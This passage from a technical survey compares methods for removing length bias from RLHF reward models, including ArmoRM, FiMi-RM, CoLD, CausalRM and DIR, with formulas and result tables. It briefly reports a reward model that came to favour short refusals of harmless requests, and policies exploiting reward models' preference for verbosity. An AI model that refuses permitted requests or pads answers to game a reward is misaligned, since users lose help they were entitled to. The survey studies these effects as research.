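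The comparison between ALBM and ODIN is harder to interpret. On prompts where annotators had rejected the longer response, both have a win rate of 54%. ALBM's whole advantage comes from prompts where annotators had preferred the longer response, as we would expect if those prompts really need more detail. But we would also expect this if GPT-4o's judgments favored length as the annotators' did, because ALBM's answers are 11% longer than ODIN's on average. Comparing policies that produce answers of equal length would help to separate these explanations.

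### ArmoRM subtracts a verbosity rating

ArmoRM, an earlier reward model, also weights a length-related score by the prompt, but it uses that score as a penalty. Wang, Xiong and colleagues described it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). They wanted a reward whose parts people could inspect and adjust, and they built it from Llama-3-8B, which developers have since replaced.

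ArmoRM predicts 19 separate ratings, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and safety. Its verbosity score comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which about 200 American annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on several qualities. The score therefore predicts how verbose a person would find the response, and two answers with the same token count can get different scores.

Wang and colleagues found that most of the other ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so any positive combination of them would inherit the bias. They corrected each rating r_i by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

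r_i′ = r_i − λ_i · r_verbose,

choosing λ_i to make the correlation between r_i′ and r_verbose zero on a reference dataset. For a Pearson correlation, λ_i would follow the same formula as the per-token penalty α. Wang and colleagues used the Spearman correlation instead, which has no such formula, and took UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from GPT-4, as the reference.

A small network called a gate then turns the prompt's features into weights g_i(x), which are never negative and sum to one. The final reward is the weighted sum of the corrected ratings:

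R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r_i′(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · r_i(x, y) − ( Σ g_i(x) · λ_i ) · r_verbose(x, y).

The second form shows that the verbosity penalty also depends on the prompt. Suppose there are only two ratings, with λ of 0.5 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.42 for a prompt where the gate weights them 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.18 for one where the weights are reversed. ALBM learns its length weight directly, whereas ArmoRM's penalty follows from how the gate weights the other ratings. The code for the released model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, applies the correction the same way, multiplying the gate's output by a fixed matrix.

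Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing the correlation with verbosity from each rating doesn't remove it from the final reward. Suppose the corrected helpfulness rating rises with verbosity on coding prompts and falls with it on medical ones, so that the two effects cancel in the reference data, while the corrected safety rating does the opposite. If a gate relied on helpfulness for coding and safety for medicine, the final reward would rise with verbosity on both.

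Such a gate could easily arise, because Wang and colleagues trained only ArmoRM's gate, not the rest of the model, with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten preference datasets. If people in those datasets preferred verbose answers on some kinds of prompt, training could lower the loss by giving more weight on those prompts to ratings that still rise with verbosity. A later reward model, URM, has a gate inspired by ArmoRM's and, according to its Hugging Face page, combines five ratings, including verbosity.

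ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model that supplied its features. That gain reflects the ratings, the gate and the verbosity correction together. Wang and colleagues did not test the correction separately, report the values of λ_i or train a policy, so ArmoRM is a precedent for the idea but provides little evidence about whether it works.

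### Can a learned weight let the bias back in?

A learned weight comes from the same preferences that made the ordinary reward model biased. Take a kind of prompt on which people pick the longer of two answers with probability p when r_Q rates them equally. The ranking loss is then lowest when σ(w · b) = p, where b is now the longer answer's lead in r_L, so

w = log( p / (1 − p) ) / b.

With the lead of 1.5 from the recursion example, a weight of 0.6 corresponds to people choosing the longer answer 71% of the time. They might do this because they want a full tutorial, or because they skimmed both answers and the longer one looked more thorough. The weight is the same in both cases, so the prompt head can learn from the comparisons where people prefer longer answers, but not where that preference is justified.

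Held-out accuracy can't show whether a preference for detail is legitimate either, since the test labels can share the annotators' bias. ODIN's 4.3-point loss on WebGPT could mean that it discarded a legitimate preference or that it stopped reproducing the annotators' mistakes.

The policy results slightly favour the first reading, since GPT-4o also rated ODIN's answers lower on prompts where the chosen response was longer, but a language model judge can have a length bias of its own. The student ratings of ODIN can't show whether its answers should have been longer, because the students compared policies whose answers had the same average length.

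Lamparth and colleagues collect further evidence that suppressing length can remove something useful. In one 2026 experiment, researchers retrained a reward model after giving less weight to certain preference pairs, including those in which a long, helpful response had beaten a short refusal. Accuracy on one set of safety prompts fell by 44 points because the model had begun to favour short refusals of harmless requests. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Hu and colleagues, who trace part of the correlation between reward and length to real differences in content.

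In another result from the same survey, Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy on rubrics, which are lists of things a good answer should include. For each prompt, longer answers tended to satisfy a larger share of the rubric. Judges who did not see the rubrics rated the trained policy about one point higher than the original for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. This was a single run with no correction for length, but it suggests that a weight that rewards length wherever people want completeness could make answers worse in other ways.

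Bu and colleagues acknowledge that length bias did not appear with every model and dataset in their preliminary experiments. Where the ordinary reward model has little length bias, a prompt-dependent weight has less to correct. A stronger test of ALBM would give annotators a concise and a padded answer with the same content, and check whether the learned weight stays near zero on prompts where they don't prefer the padded answer.

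## Modelling the length component as an explicit function

ODIN and ALBM assign the effect of length to a head that receives the whole response, and a length loss pushes its output towards a linear function of the token count. Three designs from 2025 instead model the length component as a separate function. The simplest uses a straight line with a slope chosen in advance. FiMi-RM trains a small network to find the curve relating length to reward, and CoLD trains a second language model to estimate how much of a score comes from verbosity.

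### A straight line with a fixed slope

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses reward models to choose training data rather than to score a policy's answers. Each preference pair has a label for one aspect of quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. Reward models, one for each aspect, predict the pair's labels for the other aspects, and the method keeps the pairs whose labels agree most. If all these models favoured long answers, their apparent agreement would reflect length rather than quality.

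To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as r_Q + r_L with r_L(y) = ρ · len(y), where ρ is a fixed number. Their training loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − ρ · (len(y⁺) − len(y⁻)) ).

After training, they subtract the same length term from each score difference before using it.

Subtracting the length term in both training and scoring largely defeats its purpose. If r is the network's score and the method uses s = r − ρ · len for both, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on s. A network that can infer length can raise r by ρ for every token, which cancels the subtraction and makes s an ordinary reward model. To remove the effect of length, the method would have to add ρ · len to the network's score during training, then use the network's score alone. With a flexible network, that would give the same result as training an ordinary reward model and subtracting ρ per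 token afterwards.

The published version can still have an effect if training ends before the network has cancelled the term. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward models for one pass over 30% of the preference data. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the selected pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones without using a reward model. Increasing ρ from 0 to 0.001 raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 11.7% to 13.8%, but at ρ = 0.1 the win rate was only 11.9%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the standard error of each win rate is about one percentage point.

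A linear penalty has a more direct effect when developers subtract it during policy training, because the reward model can no longer adapt to it, although the policy still can. In the GRPO runs by Lamparth and colleagues, the largest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the policy expressed more confidence in its answers.

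### How FiMi-RM learns the curve

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Kangwen Zhao, Jianfeng Cai and colleagues at the University of Science and Technology of China drop the assumption that length bias is linear. Their method, FiMi-RM, uses an ordinary reward model r(x, y) and a fitting model f(len(y)) whose only input is the response's token count.

Training begins with a warm-up in which the reward model learns from preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Zhao and colleagues deliberately let it acquire a length bias at this stage so that the fitting model has a bias to fit.

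The fitting model then learns to predict the reward model's scores from length. It first converts the token count into 32 numbers, which are sines and cosines of the count at different frequencies. Two small blocks of layers and a final linear layer turn these into one predicted reward. The whole network has about 6,400 parameters, compared with 7 or 9 billion in the reward model. Its loss is

fitting loss = −|corr(r, f)|,

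so it improves as its predictions correlate more closely with the actual scores.

In the last stage, the reward model learns to make its scores unpredictable from length while still fitting people's preferences:

debiasing loss = |corr(r, f)| + Bradley-Terry loss on r.

The fitting model and the reward model train alternately for eight steps each, starting with the fitting model. This allows the fitting model to learn any new relation with length that appears while the reward model is removing the old one.

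When each model is trained, the other's output is treated as a fixed number, a technique called stopping the gradient. This is necessary because the two models are trained with opposite objectives. Without it, the fitting loss would also change the reward model, making its scores easier to predict from length and so more biased. The debiasing loss could fall just by making the fitting model a bad predictor.

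FiMi-RM also differs from the earlier designs by never adding a length component to the reward. Correlation ignores scale, so the fitting model's output is not in reward points, and subtracting it from a score would be meaningless. In ODIN, the length head can account for the preferences that length explains, but FiMi-RM's reward model has to fit all the preferences by itself, so its two losses conflict. During the last stage, the Bradley-Terry loss rose from 0.530 to 0.566, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to people's actual choices fell from 59% to 57%. Zhao and colleagues expected the loss to rise because the model was losing a useful shortcut.

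FiMi-RM takes about 25% less time to train than a plain reward model, because updates to the tiny fitting model are fast. Both use 938 steps, but FiMi-RM uses about 350 of them to train the fitting model and never reuses the data from those steps for the reward model. Its reward model therefore gets only about 590 updates, which could account for some of the differences between the two.

### Why a Pearson loss can remove a curve

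Unlike ODIN's loss, which captures only a straight-line relation, FiMi-RM's loss measures the correlation between the score and f(len), and f can bend.

In the earlier U-shaped batch, answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens had quality scores of 1, −1, −1 and 1. ODIN's penalty on the quality head would be zero for this batch. If FiMi-RM's fitting model learned to output those scores for the four lengths, its outputs would have a correlation of 1 with the scores, and FiMi-RM's penalty would be at its maximum.

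More generally, the function of length that correlates best with the score is the average score at each length, written E[r | len]. This is because the covariance of r with any function of length equals the covariance of E[r | len] with that function. The highest possible squared correlation is

Var( E[r | len] ) / Var(r),

the share of the variation in scores that length can account for. If training brings this to zero, the average score is the same at every length.

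The scores can still depend on length in other ways. Suppose long answers score either 2 or −2 and short ones either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The average is zero at both lengths, so the fitting model detects no effect of length, but best-of-8 sampling would usually pick a long answer.

FiMi-RM also has ODIN's problem with differences between prompts, because its fitting model does not take the prompt as input and fits a single curve to all answers.

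### The evidence that the relation is curved

Zhao and colleagues plotted the fitted curve before debiasing. The reward rises almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that, the curve is much flatter and in some places falls slightly.

A straight-line correction works badly for such a curve. In the example below, the score rises by 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stays constant. The best-fitting line has a slope of 0.004 points per token, and the last column shows the score after this linear correction.

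| Length (tokens) | Score | Score after linear correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 250 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The corrected scores have no linear correlation with length, but they now peak at 100 tokens. The correction is too weak for the shortest answers and unnecessary among the longer ones. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used Qwen reward models to pick the best of eight answers. ODIN mainly shifted the choice from long answers to medium-length ones, while FiMi-RM chose more short answers.

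However, the fitted curve does not isolate length bias, because it does not control for content. A ten-token answer often leaves out something useful, so part of the steep rise may reflect real differences in quality. The bend at 100 tokens may also be specific to this dataset, where most responses are short.

Fein and colleagues applied a learned length correction to several recent reward models and found that its shape varied. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction was below 10% of the reward for shorter responses but reached 20% for long ones, and its pattern changed at around 2,000 characters. For other models, it grew roughly linearly with length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) produces a curved correction without a neural network by fitting a separate line around each length after the reward model is complete.

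### Which answer each reward model prefers

Zhao and colleagues compared FiMi-RM with a plain reward model, a linear length penalty and their own version of ODIN. They trained each on 30,000 pairs from rm-static, starting from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. People preferred the longer response in 58% of the test pairs. The last column is calculated from that 58% and the two accuracies beside it, in the same way as for ODIN's original results.

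| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, longer-chosen | Accuracy, longer-rejected | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Qwen, length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| Qwen, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Qwen, FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Gemma, plain | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
| Gemma, length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% | 66% |
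| Gemma, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Gemma, FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

FiMi-RM had the largest effect with both base models. On Qwen it picks the longer answer about as often as people do, and on Gemma slightly less often. A model with 70% accuracy on both kinds of pair would pick the longer answer 53% of the time, so little of the imbalance remains on Gemma. The paper doesn't give a length correlation for any of the models, but its plots of score against length show a flatter average line for FiMi-RM.

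ODIN did no better than the length penalty on Qwen, changing the rate by only two points. Its effect was clearer on Gemma. In its original test it changed the rate by five points, so a modest change seems typical.

Overall accuracy hardly differs between methods, and most of the gaps are smaller than the standard error, which is about 0.65 points with 5,000 test pairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that FiMi-RM's lower accuracy on longer-chosen pairs doesn't mean it is worse at judging quality, since a model could score 100% on them by always preferring the longer response. This is a fair point, but as with ODIN, higher accuracy on longer-rejected pairs isn't evidence that it is better at judging quality either.

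### Best-of-8 and DPO

In the best-of-8 test, each reward model then picked one of eight sampled answers. In the DPO test, each one relabelled the same 8,000 preference pairs, and a policy was trained on the new labels. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with the starting model's answers on AlpacaEval. The table gives length-controlled win rates, with average answer length in tokens in brackets.

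| Reward model | Qwen, best-of-8 | Gemma, best-of-8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) |
| Length penalty | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) |
| ODIN | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in every column, leading ODIN by 1.2 to 3.3 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so no single lead over ODIN is conclusive, but FiMi-RM leads in all four comparisons. It also has the highest win rates without length control. On Qwen with DPO, for example, FiMi-RM won 67.3% of comparisons and the plain reward model won 61.7%, though FiMi-RM's answers were 31% shorter.

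ODIN beat the plain reward model in all four columns and always produced shorter answers. It did better here than in the two later attempts that Lamparth and colleagues described, though three of the four gains are well under one point.

The best-of-8 and DPO tests depend only on how a reward model ranks answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences. Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO, citing the amount of computation it needs and its sensitivity to settings, but they reported one comparison with GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. FiMi-RM raised the length-controlled win rate from 58.8% to 67.4%, and answers were 22% shorter than with the plain reward model. This is the largest gain in the paper, but the comparison did not include ODIN or a length penalty.

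Not every improvement came from shorter answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained on RLHFlow, a mixture of eight preference datasets, FiMi-RM raised the best-of-8 win rate from 62.0% to 66.6% while shortening answers by only 2%.

### How much the curve contributes

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the fitting network with simpler or different functions, using Qwen and best-of-8:

| Fitting model | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
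|---|---|---|
| Original network | 72.6% | 543 |
| Straight line | 71.7% | 501 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 71.4% | 550 |
| One-dimensional convolutional network | 71.2% | 516 |
| Polynomial | 67.1% | 722 |

A straight line, f = a · len + b, does almost as well as the original network as the fitting model. Rescaling or shifting a variable does not change the magnitude of its Pearson correlation with another variable, so |corr(r, f)| equals |corr(r, len)| for any b and any nonzero a. Fitting a and b therefore has no effect on the penalty, which is the same one that ODIN applies to its quality head, but without a length head.

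Two of the paper's tables give different win rates for the plain reward model in this experiment, 68.3% and 69.3%. Depending on which is correct, the straight line achieved 79% or 72% of the full gain. The remaining 0.9 points are less than the standard error, so most of the benefit seems to come from penalizing the correlation directly rather than from modelling the curve.

The polynomial did worse than no correction. Since a polynomial can represent a straight line exactly, this was probably a training failure rather than evidence about the shape of the bias. The result still shows that a more flexible function can make the correction less reliable.

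Zhao and colleagues doubt that zero correlation with length is the right target. They note that people often prefer thorough explanations, which tend to be longer, and that some users ask for a long answer. FiMi-RM cannot account for these cases because its fitting model treats a 300-token answer the same whether the prompt asks for an essay or a date. ALBM addresses the same objection with a weight that depends on the prompt.

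### CoLD estimates verbosity in steps of reasoning

*CoLD*, by Congmin Zheng, Jiachen Zhu and colleagues, applies the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution between 0 and 1 by how likely it is to be correct. These models learn from labels that mark individual steps as right or wrong, so their scores have an absolute meaning, unlike scores learned from preference pairs.

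Zheng and colleagues first tested for length bias by making steps longer without changing the mathematics. They either repeated a step or had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite it more verbosely. In a manual check of 300 rewritten steps, 95.3% kept their original meaning. The longer versions consistently received higher scores. Because the content stays the same, this test gives more direct evidence of length bias than FiMi-RM's fitted curve.

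CoLD combines the process reward model r with a bias estimator b, a separate language model with 500 million parameters. The corrected score of a step x is

r*(x) = r(x) · σ(b) − c · σ(b) − α · len(x).

Here, c sets the strength of the estimator's correction and α is a fixed penalty per token. Zheng and colleagues justify the formula in causal terms. The first product represents the score a step gets from its correctness and length together. They subtract two terms that represent the score the step would get from length alone if it had no correctness. They include the fixed penalty as a safeguard because a neural estimator may be unreliable on unusually long steps.

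The first two terms combine into (r − c) · σ(b), so CoLD penalizes verbosity more heavily in steps that look wrong. Suppose σ(b) is 0.3 for a concise step and 0.5 for a wordy one. With c = 1.1, a value that worked well in most of the tests, the wordy version of a step with r = 0.9 scores 0.04 points lower than the concise version. For a step with r = 0.3, the difference is 0.16 points.

With c = 0.7, which gave the best accuracy for one of the models tested, the correction reverses for any step with r above 0.7. The wordy version of the step with r = 0.9 then scores 0.04 points higher, and only the fixed penalty offsets this. At the usual α of 0.0001, that penalty is 0.01 points per 100 tokens.

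### Keeping correctness out of the estimator

In joint training, the process reward model and the estimator learn together. The training loss has three parts:

cross-entropy loss on r · σ(b) + λ_r · corr(r, len)² − λ_b · corr(b, len)².

The cross-entropy loss fits the product to the correctness labels. The other parts push r's correlation with length towards zero and b's as far from zero as possible. They resemble ODIN's length loss, except that squaring removes the sign. The correlation term therefore allows b to fall with length instead of rising, which would reverse the intended correction.

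The cross-entropy formula is also odd as printed. It applies σ to the product, which lies between 0 and 1, so the predicted probability that a step is correct could never fall below 50%. The code may use an unbounded score for r, which would change the numbers in the examples above.

The estimator b receives the text of the step, and the cross-entropy loss trains both models to predict correctness, so b could learn to recognize correct mathematics. Subtracting b would then remove some of the correctness signal from the score. The same risk applies to Shen and colleagues' bias expert, and CoLD uses their remedy of adding noise to the input.

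CoLD adds its noise by shifting each token's vocabulary ID by a random amount of up to five and rounding down, so roughly nine out of ten tokens become different tokens. The step keeps its length but loses most of its meaning. Requiring the estimator to correlate with length also pushes it towards measuring verbosity.

With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, removing the noise lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 47.2% on the MATH500 benchmark and from 73.8% to 71.4% on GSM-Plus. The chosen solutions also became longer. Tripling the noise made little difference. Zheng and colleagues conclude that without noise the estimator picks up information about correctness. The results fit that explanation but don't directly measure what the estimator has learned.

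In one example, the estimator gave similar scores to a correct step and an incorrect one of similar length. In another, two sentences with the same length and different meanings produced nearly identical attention patterns, which show how strongly a model links each token to the others. A few examples can't rule out that correctness affects the estimator, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may still have some influence.

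### CoLD's results

In the main test, a reward model chooses one of 16 solutions to each problem. A solution's score is the lowest score among its steps. MATH500 contains 500 competition problems, and GSM-Plus contains variations on school maths problems. The table gives results for solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and includes Zheng and colleagues' versions of two methods from earlier sections.

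| Method | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 average length | GSM-Plus accuracy | GSM-Plus average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain process reward model | 44.8% | 556 | 71.0% | 325 |
| Length penalty | 44.8% | 495 | 71.5% | 300 |
| Product of experts | 45.8% | 436 | 72.5% | 303 |
| ALBM | 43.0% | 595 | 72.2% | 364 |
| CoLD | 49.2% | 313 | 73.8% | 203 |

CoLD chose the shortest solutions and was right most often. However, eight of the 16 candidates were artificially lengthened copies of the other eight, so a reward model could achieve much of the reduction in length by avoiding the copies. The reduction would be smaller with ordinary samples. Choosing an original over its padded copy does not change whether the answer is right, so the accuracy gain is better evidence that CoLD also improved the choice between different solutions.

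That gain was smaller with weaker models. On MATH500, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 37.2% for MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a difference of one problem, and from 30.4% to 31.4% for MuggleMath-13B. The gain was larger with two recent models, with accuracy rising from 85.2% to 90.4% for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6% to 91.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Both models' solutions were also about 30% shorter.

In Zheng and colleagues' ablation of CoLD with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, joint training with the estimator produced most of the accuracy gain on MATH500, reaching 48.2% without the fixed linear penalty. Average length was still 495, and adding the penalty cut it to 313, which accounted for three-quarters of the total shortening. On GSM-Plus, the penalty accounted for less than a third of the shortening. The best value of α was small, and raising it from 0.0001 to 0.01 reduced MATH500 accuracy from 49.2% to 42.4%.

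Developers can also train the estimator alone and attach it to an existing process reward model. With solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this raised MATH500 accuracy by 0.8 to 4 points for all three existing reward models that *CoLD* tested. With solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B, however, adding the estimator to one of these models, EurusPRM, lowered accuracy from 43.2% to 42.0%.

Zheng and colleagues also used CoLD as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with GRPO. This policy solved more MATH500 problems and gave shorter answers than one trained with the uncorrected process reward model. However, they show this result only in a graph and do not compare CoLD with any other length correction in that test.

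## Separating length inside the hidden representation

The features h(x, y) from which a reward model computes its score can already encode the length of the response. Most of the designs so far deal with length in the scores, but CausalRM (January 2026) and DIR (December 2025) deal with it in the features. CausalRM splits the features into two parts and lets the reward head use only one. DIR keeps the features whole but trains them not to encode which of two responses is longer.

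### How CausalRM divides the features

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses linear layers to turn h into two shorter vectors. The "causal" vector, z_c, has 128 entries and is meant to hold whatever determines people's preferences. The "non-causal" vector, z_n, has 512 entries and is meant to hold attributes such as length and style. During training, each entry is a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on h. The reward is a weighted sum of the entries of z_c, so z_n cannot affect it directly.

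A second head, the adversary, tries to predict from z_n which response people preferred. If a(z_n) is its score for a response, its loss on a pair is

adversary loss = −log σ( a(z_n⁺) − a(z_n⁻) ).

Training should adjust the adversary's weights to lower this loss, and the layers that produce z_n to raise it by removing the information the adversary uses. Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, does both in one training step. A reversal layer between z_n and the adversary leaves z_n unchanged in the forward pass but multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass.

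Suppose one entry of z_n is 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the rejected one, and the adversary gives this entry a weight of 2. The adversary's loss is then −log σ(2), or 0.13. The reversed gradient narrows the gap between the two values, whereas an ordinary gradient would widen it and make the prediction easier. When the two values are equal, the adversary's prediction is no better than chance, and its loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training overshoots and the adversary assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, its next updates change the sign of its weight.

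The complete loss for the features is

preference loss + 0.001 · KL(z_c) + 0.001 · KL(z_n) + 0.001 · reconstruction loss − 0.05 · adversary loss.

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss on the reward from z_c. Each KL term measures how far the distributions of the entries are from a standard normal distribution. An entry that follows this distribution for every response carries no information. The KL terms therefore penalize the model for storing information, an approach known as an information bottleneck. *InfoRM* (2024) applied one to reward models to filter out irrelevant features, and CausalRM extends that method. The reconstruction loss is the squared error of a linear layer that predicts h from z_c and z_n together.

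### What keeps the two parts from emptying

The preference loss protects z_c. If z_c held no information, the model could not tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

The reward does not depend on z_n, and the KL term and the adversary both push information out of it. Only the reconstruction loss favors keeping information in z_n. z_n may encode length if that helps to reconstruct h, but z_c can encode it too, because no term penalizes overlap between the two parts.

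Yang and colleagues removed the terms one at a time and measured accuracy on pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. The first column of figures gives accuracy on test problems from the same sources as the training data, and the second gives accuracy on five other benchmarks.

| Version | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Full CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% |
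| No reconstruction loss | 68.5% | 83.1% |
| No adversary | 67.0% | 81.5% |
| No split (z_c only) | 66.1% | 82.5% |
| No KL terms | 60.4% | 74.6% |

Every term improves accuracy, but these figures don't measure what each part contains. The paper does not report a direct check, which would involve training new classifiers to predict length from z_c and from z_n.

### Where length goes without a length label

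CausalRM never receives the length of a response. It learns what belongs in z_c from people's preferences, which causes a problem precisely when people choose the longer response more often. Length then helps to predict their choices, so the preference loss pushes length into z_c and the adversary pushes it out of z_n.

The adversary is only a weighted sum of the entries of z_n, so it can do no better than guessing when the average z_n of preferred responses equals the average z_n of rejected ones. If an entry of z_n simply recorded length, preferred and rejected responses would have to be equally long on average to meet this condition. In most of the preference datasets discussed so far, the longer response is preferred more often, so such an entry would probably help the adversary and training would remove it.

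The information bottleneck is unlikely to remove length from z_c either. In the Stack dataset, people preferred the longer response in 59.6% of pairs, so knowing which response is longer would lower the preference loss by about 0.019 per pair. If z_c stored this in one entry, with a mean of 1 for the long response, a mean of −1 for the short one and a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL term would rise by 2.3 for each response. At a weight of 0.001, that would add 0.0046 per pair to the total loss, about a quarter of the reduction in preference loss.

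Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned z_c contains the true causes of the reward and nothing else, up to an invertible transformation. The proof assumes data from several environments, in which the spurious features vary while the causes affect the reward in the same way. It also requires z_c to have the same distribution in every environment. The training loss uses no environment labels and has no term to enforce this condition, so we cannot conclude from the theorem that a trained CausalRM has found the right split.

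The losses separate features that predict preferences from features that do not. This separates length from quality only if length does not predict preferences, and in that case there is little length bias to remove. Describing the separation as "causal" does not solve the problem, since length is a cause of the labels if annotators choose long answers because they look thorough.

CausalRM did better in one experiment than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred training responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time. They then added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of response in the test data. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy on dialogues like those in training fell by 11.4 points for the ordinary reward model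 and 1.7 points for CausalRM. A phrase this predictive should have passed easily into z_c, so the training losses alone do not explain why CausalRM relied on it so little.

### CausalRM's length test and its policies

For the length test, Yang and colleagues took the preferred maths solutions, sorted them into groups by length and averaged the reward in each group. They report the standard deviation of these averages, which is zero if the average reward is the same in every group. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the regularization term from *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Without the adversary, CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13, and without the split it was 0.14.

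CausalRM's scores clearly vary least with length here, but the test provides little evidence about wordiness. The baseline reward models gave long solutions lower scores, so CausalRM reduced a bias against length. The test also uses only preferred solutions, so it mostly compares solutions to different problems and has the same weakness as a pooled correlation.

In another test, Yang and colleagues did compare answers to the same prompt, replacing a correct final answer with a wrong one and leaving the rest of the solution unchanged. CausalRM's reward fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that CausalRM is more sensitive to correctness than the ordinary reward model. The paper does not include the equivalent test for length, which would pad a solution without changing its content.

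The policy results are strong. The table shows the average accuracy of maths policies trained with PPO from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward model GoalRM learns its features by contrasting preferred and rejected responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy, same sources | Accuracy, other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
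| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM collapsed largely because of formatting, as its policy often left out the boxed final answer that the grader checks for. CausalRM leads GoalRM by only 1.5 and 1.1 points, but the paper averages three runs, and the spread between them is smaller than either lead.

In open-ended dialogue, the language model Qwen3-Max compared answers from the CausalRM policy with those from a policy trained on the ordinary reward model. On prompts like those in training, CausalRM won 54.8% of comparisons and lost 12.1%, and on other benchmarks it won 51.3% and lost 16.1%. Two other language model judges also preferred it. The paper doesn't report the policies' answer lengths or length-controlled win rates, so we do not know whether CausalRM makes a policy less wordy. It also compares CausalRM with ODIN only as reward models, with no policy trained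 on ODIN's reward.

### DIR trains a length detector and then defeats it

Li and colleagues, who presented DIR at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, do use a length label. For each preference pair, b is 1 if the preferred response is longer and 0 otherwise. A small classifier with two layers receives the difference between the two responses' features,

Δh = h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻),

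and predicts b. The reward model trains to fit people's preferences while making the classifier fail.

DIR's one length component is the classifier, which is used only as a detector. Its output is not part of the reward, so there is no r_L to add during training or remove afterwards. As in FiMi-RM, the reward model must fit all the preferences with its own score.

DIR is designed to minimize the mutual information between Δh and b, which is the amount by which knowing Δh reduces uncertainty about b. If both values of b are equally common, the uncertainty starts at log 2, or 0.69. If an ideal classifier can predict b from Δh with 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.33, so the mutual information is 0.37.

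The reward is a function of the features, so the difference between two scores cannot contain more information about b than Δh does (the data processing inequality). Removing length information from Δh therefore also removes it from the score difference.

Calculating mutual information exactly is impractical for features with thousands of entries. Li and colleagues instead use the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, or CLUB, which compares the classifier's performance on true labels with its performance on shuffled ones:

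CLUB = average of log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average of log q(b_j | Δh_i).

Here q is the probability the classifier gives to a label. The first average uses each pair's own label, and the second combines each pair's features with the labels of all pairs in the batch. In the example above, the first average is −0.33 and the second is −1.20, so CLUB is 0.88. The true value is 0.37, but CLUB is an upper bound and can be well above it. If the classifier can only give each label a probability of 50%, both averages are −0.69 and CLUB is zero.

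CLUB is a reliable upper bound only if the classifier is close to the best possible one. A weak classifier could produce a low value even when the features still reveal length. To keep the classifier accurate, Li and colleagues update it before each update of the reward model and give it a learning rate 500 times higher.

The paper defines the debiasing loss as the negative of CLUB and then minimizes it, which would make length easier to detect. This is probably a misprint, since the trained reward model's length correlation went down.

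### A constraint on answers to the same prompt

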